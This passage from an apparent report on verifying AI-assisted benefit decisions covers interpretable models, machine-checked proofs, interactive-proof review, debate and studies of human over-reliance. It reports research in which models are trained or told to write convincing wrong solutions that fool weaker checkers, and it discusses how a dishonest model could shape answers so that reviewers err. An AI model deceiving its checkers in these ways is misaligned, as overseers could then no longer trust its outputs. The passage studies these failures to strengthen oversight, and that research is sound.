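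(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

The result is below 0.8 because the network considered the statement unlikely to begin with. If the benefits network had started with a 0.55 chance that an unemployed applicant had no income, a reading of the same strength would give Leonelli's figure:

(0.55 × 0.8) ÷ (0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

Other combinations would give the same result. The eligibility figure is harder to explain. If eligibility strictly required having no income, its probability could not exceed 0.83, but the table gives 0.87. Some people with an income may still qualify, or the numbers may only be illustrative. An applicant who wanted to challenge the result would need the missing tables to find out.

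Leonelli has not built the system, but Rabaey and colleagues have combined a Bayesian network with software that reads clinical notes, and the network helped fill gaps in the notes and correct contradictions. However, they used simulated patients and already knew which variables affected which, whereas a council would have to work that out.

In the grant case, if the network gave a 0.73 chance that the 500 was a disability back-payment, the chance that the applicant qualified would also be 0.73, because everything else is certain. But the council shouldn't pay or refuse on that basis when it could ask. The number is more useful to the caseworker for deciding which fact to check.

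### Question-option-criteria tables

Some decisions require a choice between imperfect options and have no rule that settles them. A question-option-criteria table sets out the choice by giving each criterion a weight and each option a score. Suppose the council is deciding how to help a family whose boiler has failed, and a language model scores two options out of 10:

| Criterion | Weight | Cash grant | Repair by the council |
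|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Low cost | 0.3 | 4 | 6 |
| Lasting benefit | 0.2 | 5 | 9 |
| Weighted total | | 6.2 | 6.1 |

The grant wins narrowly. A caseworker who weighted speed at 0.4 and lasting benefit at 0.3 would get 5.9 for the grant and 6.5 for the repair, so the disagreement is easy to trace to the weights. The scores are less transparent, because the table doesn't show why the model gave the grant 8 for speed, and a 7 would have made the repair win.

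*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (Jansen and Pehlke, 2025) uses the term "explainability barrier" for the line between the model's hidden reasoning and the visible calculation. In their system, AI agents representing different stakeholders suggest options and criteria, merge their lists and score the options. The aim is to move as many steps as possible into the visible calculation.

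Seven models were tested on 102 investment proposals to a decentralised autonomous organisation, an online group whose members vote on how to spend shared funds. The members had approved 70. GPT-5's answers matched the members' decisions on 53 proposals, while a small open-weight model's matched on 75, mainly because it approved nearly everything.

Jansen and Pehlke considered wrongly approving a proposal ten times as bad as wrongly rejecting one:

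cost = proposals only the members approved + 10 × proposals only the model approved

GPT-5 did best, with a penalty of 46 + 10 × 3 = 76. The paper interprets this as a sign that more capable models are more aware of risk. But a program that rejected every proposal would have had a penalty of 70, lower than any model's. The members' votes are also a doubtful standard for good decisions, and the test did not measure whether the tables helped anyone understand or challenge a result.

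A weighted table would be a poor way to apply the savings limit, because a high score for need could offset savings above the limit. It would be better suited to a discretionary fund, where the council is supposed to weigh considerations against each other.

### What remains hidden

All these designs still depend on a language model to turn documents into fields or scores, and nobody can inspect how it does so. But a single field is much easier to check than a whole decision, especially if the model has quoted its source.

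Some facts don't fit easily into fields. Leonelli notes that a document may state a person's employment status directly, deny it, or only imply it through financial evidence. The same term can also refer to different variables in different contexts. In a benefits letter, "arrears" means money owed to the applicant, but in a rent statement it means money the applicant owes. Other information may not fit any fixed set of categories. If the applicant is looking after 1,000 for a relative, that money doesn't clearly belong in a field called "total savings".

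According to Leonelli, this gap between language and variables is "currently unsolved at scale". The model might consistently miss the words that show a condition is met. The network would then calculate wrong probabilities even though its structure is correct, and inspecting the network alone would not reveal the problem. It is also unclear how to turn a language model's confidence into evidence for the network, because the model assigns probabilities to words rather than to the facts the network uses.

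Somebody also has to write the structure and keep it up to date. Simpson and colleagues point out that their software guarantees only that the rules will be executed correctly, not that they cover all the relevant law or translate it properly. A missing page caused the chatbot to make one wrong refusal that we know of, but a missing rule in the software would affect every applicant with a disability back-payment. The council should therefore ask welfare specialists to write test cases, including this one, and rerun them after every change.

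Learning the rules from past decisions would save work but could preserve old mistakes. If caseworkers had often overlooked the disregard, a network trained on their decisions would probably overlook it too. Leonelli warns that such a network could produce coherent but wrong records, and that people might trust them more than a chatbot's answer because they look orderly.

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, measured how much the human work matters. They asked GPT-5 to calculate the tax owed in 100 cases:

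| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 calculates the tax directly | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 writes the rules and facts as a program | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| People write the rules, and GPT-5 adds the facts | 86 | 9 | 5 |

In the most accurate version, GPT-5 also received five similar cases that people had translated into programs. Without these examples, it made fewer mistakes by writing programs than by calculating directly, but mainly because many of the programs didn't run and so gave no answer. The test used tax rules with the ambiguities removed, which made them easier than real ones.

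### The debate over interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that, from the start, organisations should use models people can understand. An explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. Rudin also disputes the belief that interpretable models are less accurate. When the data is a table of meaningful facts, simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

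The main example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. The simpler model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can see that this model uses sex and can object to that.

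A long form also leaves more room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) offers some support. It reports that simple models won 80% of comparisons in which conditions had shifted, but says publication bias affects the available studies.

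Leonelli accepts much of Rudin's criticism but argues that organisations now depend on language models and that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". A decision tree reaches a result through a series of simple questions, so it can't read a letter from the benefits office. That is a good reason to use a language model to read the letter, but not to make the decision. Once the form is complete, a tree that checks whether countable savings exceed 6,000 is enough. Leonelli's framework also leaves the decision to an interpretable model, so Leonelli and Rudin disagree less than it seems.

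A third approach is to make the language model itself more interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs trained with a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts. The model calculates its output as a sum, so users can see how much each concept contributed, though part of the sum has no label. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training, which is promising for a small model. But a caseworker who learned that "savings" and "benefits" had contributed to a refusal still wouldn't know whether the model had applied the disregard.

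### Which decisions suit explicit rules

The best evidence on accuracy comes from tax law. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) compared language models answering alone with the same models translating the facts for a program that applied human-written rules. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the twelve models.

| Model | Tax owed, alone | Tax owed, with rules | Yes-or-no questions, alone | Yes-or-no questions, with rules |
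|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 82% | 83% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 83% | 94% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 88% | 95% | 87% |

The rules helped with calculations, though much less for the newer models, but they made answers to yes-or-no questions less accurate. Accuracy fell most on questions about concepts, such as whether someone counts as a dependant. Gemini 3 Pro got 92% of these right without the rules and 80% with them.

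When Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the amounts in both the tax rules and the cases, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on yes-or-no questions involving numbers fell from 99% to 75% without the explicit rules but stayed at 98% with them. The models may have memorised some of the original test. Some of the new questions also used wrong amounts within 1–5% of the right one, which may have made them harder for a model doing its own arithmetic.

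Simpson and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine sets of legal questions that other researchers had written. Their system correctly judged whether evidence counted as hearsay in 45 of 47 cases, compared with 35 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. The team chose three of the nine sets because those sets suited the method, and chose the other six at random. On the six random sets, the system's advantage over two Claude models was small enough to be due to chance.

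Explicit rules therefore suit decisions with written criteria, facts that documents can establish, and enough similar cases to justify the work of encoding the criteria. They are especially useful when thresholds change, because the council could raise the savings limit by editing one number. They are much less suitable for judging whether an applicant's story is credible or whether their hardship is "exceptional". When an application raises both kinds of question, the council could use the rules to calculate countable savings and have a caseworker judge hardship and record the reasons separately.

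## Checking the claim without seeing the reasoning

A person can have good reason to accept a model's claim without knowing anything about how the model reached it, if they can reliably check the claim itself. The clearest examples are in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without any information about who or what wrote it.

### Machine-checked proof

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it has about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Nobody could have read it in a day, but by the following day the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, had certified it as correct.

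A formal proof spells out an argument in enough detail for software to check every step against the basic rules of logic. People used to write these proofs by hand. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that it took about 20 years of human labour to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

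Claude's reasoning could have been brilliant or muddled, and the check would have come out the same. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) bases its verdict on four conditions:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid, according to several independently written checkers.

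A computer can test the last three conditions, but people have to judge the first. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such checks, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how that judgment can go wrong. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but allows the numbers to be 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. Lean still accepts it as a legitimate statement. No valid proof of it could exist, but a different mistake might produce a true but trivial statement, and a proof of that would pass.

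Mathematicians had settled the wording of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of it in Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved Mathlib's version. For other results, it is less certain that the code states the claimed theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with a Lean proof" could easily have assumed so.

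The checking software can also have faults. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used a bug to make Lean display check marks beside a nonsensical proof (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Two parts of the software disagreed about whether a piece of text was empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions revealed the trick, because it included an extra one about the compiler. Rubinstein checked the same list for Alpöge's proof and found only Lean's three standard assumptions (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A second checker, written independently of Lean's own, also accepted Alpöge's proof.

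Understanding the proof has taken longer. Rubinstein is writing a readable guide to it, but the 265-page draft of 22 November still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Mathematicians therefore have very good reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, though most of them cannot yet explain why it is true.

The grant refusal shows why the formal statement matters. The council's chatbot could have correctly proved that the applicant's total savings, 6,200, exceed 6,000. But the council's rule is about countable savings, so the chatbot would have proved the wrong claim.

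### A person with limited time as the checker

Few everyday claims come with a formal proof, and a caseworker has to check them by hand in the time available. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s under the name "interactive proofs". A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks it questions, chosen partly at random, before deciding whether to accept the claim.

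The verifier can make two kinds of error. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) defines a soundness error as accepting a false claim, even from a prover that is trying to deceive, and a completeness error as rejecting an honest proof of a true claim. Both errors can be extremely rare when the verifier is a computer program. For six families of problems in that paper, the chance of accepting a false claim is below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million.

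Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, put a person in the verifier's place. Their prover is a language model with unlimited computing power, which may be dishonest. The person never sees inside the model and has the time and attention for at most *T* rounds. In each round the person asks for a detail and checks the answer. One failed check ends the review with a rejection, and so does running out of rounds. The review has two targets:

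- accept a false claim with probability at most δ (delta)
- reject a true claim with probability at most γ (gamma)

The running example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser asks whether a speaker called Lee can attend both a session from 10:00 to 10:30 and one from 10:15 to 10:45. The sessions overlap, so the claim is false, and the organiser has learned this without reading the rest of the schedule or making a better one.

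Accepting the schedule is harder, because a few passed checks might simply have missed the conflict. The strength of a passed check depends on two numbers. The first, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly. The second, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. Together they limit how often a false claim can pass in practice:

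*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

Suppose a check exposes a false claim half the time and the person carries it out correctly 90% of the time. Then *q̄* = 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by *q̄*, and the person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ. For a δ of 5%, the score has to reach 20. Five passed checks would give only 1 ÷ 0.55⁵ ≈ 19.9, so the person needs six.

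The first theorem guarantees that this rule meets the target for false claims, whatever strategy the model uses:

P(accept a false claim) ≤ δ

The proof relies on the score not rising on average when the claim is false. In that case, a check raises the score from *M* to *M*/*q̄* with probability at most *q̄* and otherwise drops it to 0, so its average after the check is at most *q̄* × *M*/*q̄* = *M*. A score that starts at 1, never goes below 0 and does not rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20.

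The second theorem covers true claims. It needs a third number, *a*, the lowest chance that an honest model answers a question adequately. If the score can reach the threshold in *K* rounds and *K* is no more than *T*, then

P(accept a true claim) ≥ *a*₁*c*₁ × *a*₂*c*₂ × … × *a*ₖ*c*ₖ

where K is the last round in the product. With six checks, perfect answers and a person who is right 90% of the time, the guarantee is only 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. The true figure could be higher, because some mistakes would not cause a rejection, but a council could not count on that.

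Neither theorem requires the rounds to be independent, so the model's answers and the person's questions can adapt to earlier rounds. The first theorem holds even if the model gives false answers, but the second requires honest answers, since a model can always make a true claim fail the check by withholding them.

### How many checks to make

Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected. The illustration below assumes that the reviewer never overlooks a fault in a false claim, and that a true claim survives each check with probability 0.98 because the model sometimes cites the wrong record or the reviewer misreads a correct one.

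Suppose a claim has 20 requirements, one of them is broken, and the reviewer checks one at random each round. The claim passes each check with probability 0.95. The reviewer needs 59 passed checks to bring the chance of false acceptance below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁸ is about 5.1% and 0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8%. A true claim would pass that many checks only 30% of the time. Checking all 20 requirements once would be quicker and would always find the broken one.

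| Review | Checks | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 requirements at random each round | 59 | 4.8% | 30% |
| All 20 requirements, once each | 20 | 0% | 67% |
| A check that exposes a false claim half the time | 5 | 3.1% | 90% |

The last row is far better than the others, so it is worth looking for checks that can expose a fault anywhere in a claim. Zhang and colleagues use one that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a model gives this answer, in which the last number should be 50:

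(1 2 / 3 4) × (5 6 / 7 8) = (19 22 / 43 51)

The slash separates the rows. The reviewer picks 0 or 1 at random for each column, say 1 and 1, and adds up the columns that got a 1. In the second grid this gives 5 + 6 = 11 and 7 + 8 = 15. Multiplying the first grid by those two numbers gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. Adding the same columns of the model's answer gives 41 and 94, so the answer is wrong. A choice of 1 and 0 would have missed the mistake, because it leaves out the column with the wrong number. A wrong answer fails this check at least half the time, however large the grids are.

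Zhang and colleagues compare five of these checks with multiplying two 20-by-20 grids in full. For the same total effort, the false-acceptance limit is 3.3% for the five checks and 6.2% for the full calculation, where the person is more likely to make a mistake. But they chose the figures for mental load themselves. When they halve the assumed load of the full calculation, its limit falls to 3.4% and it also meets both targets.

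Checking is harder in their conference schedule example, where ten sessions produce 100 requirements. With random draws and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, meeting a 5% target would take 332 passed checks, but the reviewer has time for only 20. In such cases, they recommend improving the checks or the tools, since a longer conversation may not help.

Zhang and colleagues still let the reviewer follow hunches by mixing questions about suspicious entries with random draws, as long as the reviewer fixes the chance of a random draw before each round. The questions based on hunches don't strengthen the guarantee, however, so if only one question in five were random, the schedule would require 1,663 passed checks.

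### Simulations with one model checking another

The experiments that accompany the theorems had no human participants. One language model answered a multiple-choice question and supported its answer with a few separate claims. A second model could accept, reject or challenge the weakest claim. Most of the runs come from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), which used the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 questions from the broader and harder Humanity's Last Exam.

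The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's original answer without any change.

| Questions | Answering model | Checking model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
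| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

For the first two pairs, acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right. When Haiku accepted Sonnet's original answer to a GPQA question, the answer was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% when Haiku did not accept it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same pair did no better than chance, and Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to find the weak points. A council that used one chatbot to check another would need to test the pair on its own cases, because good results on easier questions might not carry over.

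Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend answers it knew were wrong, and Haiku accepted 12 of 198. When they added that the checker was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These results do not show how reliably people would check, because Haiku does not get tired and has different knowledge from a caseworker. The experiments also do not test the theorems, because the checking models chose their own questions, with no known chance of exposing an error, and could accept an answer without asking any. Sedoc and colleagues accept that the formal guarantees do not transfer to this setting. Nobody has yet measured *c* for people doing this kind of review. Even a good average value of *c* would not be enough, because a dishonest model could give accurate answers in a form that makes reviewers more likely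 to err.

### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also try to make answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only to get school maths problems right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

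The researchers then added a much smaller model as a checker. They trained the large model to play two roles. In the helpful role it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the checker, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. Between rounds they retrained the checker on both kinds of solution. Over time people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly, even though the training had used only the small model's judgements. People also became worse at spotting mistakes in the sneaky solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. This training therefore helps only if people end up using the model in its helpful role.

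Training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of the checkable model at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be right. To avoid this loss, they give the two jobs to different models. One solves the problem, and another rewrites the solution to make it easier to check without changing the answer. In their test the pair scored 56.9%, almost the same as the solver alone, while their version of the older method scored 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, and the models were small and old.

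The rewritten solution is useful for checking the answer, but it is not an account of how the first model reached it.

### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope each model will point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. A caseworker using one chatbot is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

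*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Across five experiments, 507 people judged pairs of statements about unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

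This is some evidence that debate helps people correct false beliefs, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The debate group also started with lower accuracy, which gave it more room to improve. A weighted vote among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

In an earlier experiment with similar results, people judging claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Consultancy also tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result, because the consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. A more capable chatbot could therefore make a caseworker's decisions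 worse when the chatbot is wrong.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker model gives mixed results. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% in one setting. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate worked better than three other ways of supervising a stronger model, but all four did worse as the gap in ability grew.

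In the grant case, the council could ask a second chatbot to argue for paying the grant. That task would call for a close look at the 500 from the benefits office, and the chatbot might question whether the 500 should count. But if it had the same 13 pages of the rulebook, it could only raise the question, and the first chatbot could reply that nothing in those pages excludes the 500.

### Decisions that rest on judgement

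Debate can at least be used on questions without a definite answer, but the guarantees of an interactive proof require a claim that is either true or false and a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude contested judgements, creative work and personal preferences, as well as claims whose evidence is unavailable.

Suppose the council's chatbot classifies an applicant's hardship as not "exceptional". The caseworker could ask it ten questions about the applicant's debts, health and family, and get ten sensible answers. Each answer might be useful, but no one can calculate how likely a wrong judgement is to go undetected after all ten questions, because two experienced caseworkers could disagree about what counts as a wrong judgement.

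Many important decisions are hard to check, including whether a candidate would do a job well, though the facts behind them may be easy to check.

### What the caseworker can check

The hardship grant is easier to check than most cases because it depends largely on arithmetic and written rules. The chatbot's refusal also depends on an unstated claim that every deposit counts as savings.

| Claim | Check | What the check leaves open |
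|---|---|---|
| The bank statement shows savings of 6,200 | Read the closing balance | Whether the applicant has other accounts |
| 6,200 − 500 = 5,700 | Repeat the subtraction | Nothing |
| The 500 is a back-payment of disability benefit | Read the letter from the benefits office | Whether the letter is genuine |
| Every deposit counts as savings | Compare each deposit with each rule on disregarded savings | Whether the list of rules is complete |
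| The applicant's hardship is exceptional | No check with a known chance of exposing an error | The judgement itself |

Checking the fourth claim would have exposed the mistake. Suppose the statement shows 8 deposits and the rulebook has 5 rules on disregarded savings. Of the 40 possible comparisons, only the one between the 500 deposit and the rule on disability back-payments shows that the claim is false. If the caseworker drew comparisons at random, allowing repeats, it would take 119 passed checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, even if the caseworker never made a mistake. Going through all 40 would be much quicker. The caseworker could start with deposits of 200 or more, because the applicant is 200 over the limit and no smaller deposit could change the result by itself.

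The caseworker must take the list of rules from the full rulebook, not from the chatbot. In the conference example, the organiser writes the list of requirements before the conversation starts, so the model can't influence what gets checked. The council's chatbot never received the page containing the missing rule, so any list it wrote would have left that rule out. The caseworker could then have checked every item on the list correctly, found nothing wrong, and refused the grant with more confidence than before.

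## Testing whether people catch errors

A caseworker with the full rulebook and enough time could catch the chatbot's wrong refusal. To find out how often caseworkers would catch such errors, the council has to test them on cases whose correct outcomes it already knows and count their mistakes.

### Why "users found it helpful" is the wrong measure

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation helped them, as Anbalagan and colleagues did in the trial where 92% of users approved of the ranked evidence. But people can approve of an explanation that misleads them. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people to rate from 1 to 7 how well a chatbot's responses justified its answers. Adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 when the answer was right, and from 2.81 to 5.51 when it was wrong.

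People's preferences are also a poor guide to which format helps them find mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted error.

| Format | Preferred it overall | Reported an error in a correct solution | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
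| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for finding errors. Participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the easiest format for locating errors. They located most of the errors in it, but they also reported errors in a fifth of the correct solutions.

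The exact ranking is uncertain because each participant checked only one solution per format for errors. The factual questions also had planted errors in only two formats, so the mix of problems differed between formats.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Under the usual definition, people rely on a model appropriately when they accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

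Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that this definition judges people by outcomes they could not have known. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files and the model recommends lending to both. If one repays and the other defaults, the definition counts following the advice as appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person followed the model when it was expected to do better than they would. Someone who is right 60% of the time should usually follow a model that is right 99.999% of the time, even though it will occasionally be wrong.

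The objection matters less for the hardship grant, because the rulebook settles who qualifies before the caseworker decides, so the council can fairly count both kinds of mistake. It needs to count both, because counting over-reliance alone would give a perfect score to a caseworker who rejected all the chatbot's advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review in which under-reliance was the more common problem, although most of the experiments below concentrate on over-reliance.

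### The earlier experiments

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 80 people could judge whether claims were true. Other people had based the claims on Wikipedia articles and made them as misleading as possible. Participants who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Ten relevant Wikipedia passages raised accuracy to 73%, and an explanation from GPT-3.5 raised it to 74%. Participants were much faster with the explanations, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 with the passages.

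The averages hid a serious problem, because the explanations made people less accurate when GPT-3.5 was wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

GPT-3.5 was right about 78% of the claims, and people who read its explanations did slightly worse than they would have by accepting every verdict. Showing people arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance but also removed much of the benefit when the model was right.

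When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that people agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, but 69.7% when it contained a contradiction. Caseworkers would not have this clue in the grant refusal, because its two figures and its conclusion are consistent.

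*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting advice. The study showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but it picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

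When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, these delays reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48% and raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people working without AI picked the right one 49% of the time in the same cases, so the delays removed only part of the harm. Accuracy across all the meals was almost the same with the delays (57%) as without them (56%).

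People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. With these designs, participants who enjoyed demanding mental work found the best replacement more often when the AI was wrong, while the improvement for everyone else was small enough to be due to chance. Both groups got better at picking the ingredient to remove.

### When an explanation helps people decide

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify. In their clearest example, an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the route, so anyone can check whether the route crosses a wall. An accurate account of how the AI searched the maze would be much less useful.

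Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 tests in which people made decisions with an AI's help. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and each time the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three the AI's advice and confidence scores had the same effect without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, so their judgement may have affected the pattern.

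The maze also shows why the grant refusal is hard to check. A drawn route can prove that a way out exists, but a drawn dead end can't rule out other routes. The chatbot could justify approving the grant by citing the rule on disability back-payments. To justify a refusal, it would have to show that no rule excludes any of the applicant's savings, which a short explanation can't do.

### Sources beside the answer

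Kim and colleagues also tested whether links to sources helped. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions with a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often people's answers agreed with the chatbot's.

| What the chatbot gave | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
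| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with wrong answers partly because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in an earlier test. Sources still had a better effect than explanations, because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, while explanations increased agreement with both.

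The best design depends on how often the chatbot is right. In this experiment, people were right 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time and people had agreed with it at the same rates, their accuracy would have been:

- Sources alone: 0.9 × 73.4% + 0.1 × 31.8% ≈ 69.2%
- Sources and explanation: 0.9 × 79.9% + 0.1 × 23.1% ≈ 74.2%

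A design that looks safer in a test full of errors could therefore produce more mistakes in ordinary work.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. Reading the sources probably helped, though the people who clicked may also have been more careful.

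People open evidence far more often when it is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents beside each of eight AI fact-checks and asked 208 people to either use the AI's verdict or do more research. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. Among people who received only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55–57% of those who also received a written explanation.

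Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no clear difference. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much of this difference came from reading it. Participants could also choose more research instead of giving an answer, which makes the results hard to compare with those of Kim and colleagues.

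### Missing steps in a reasoning trace

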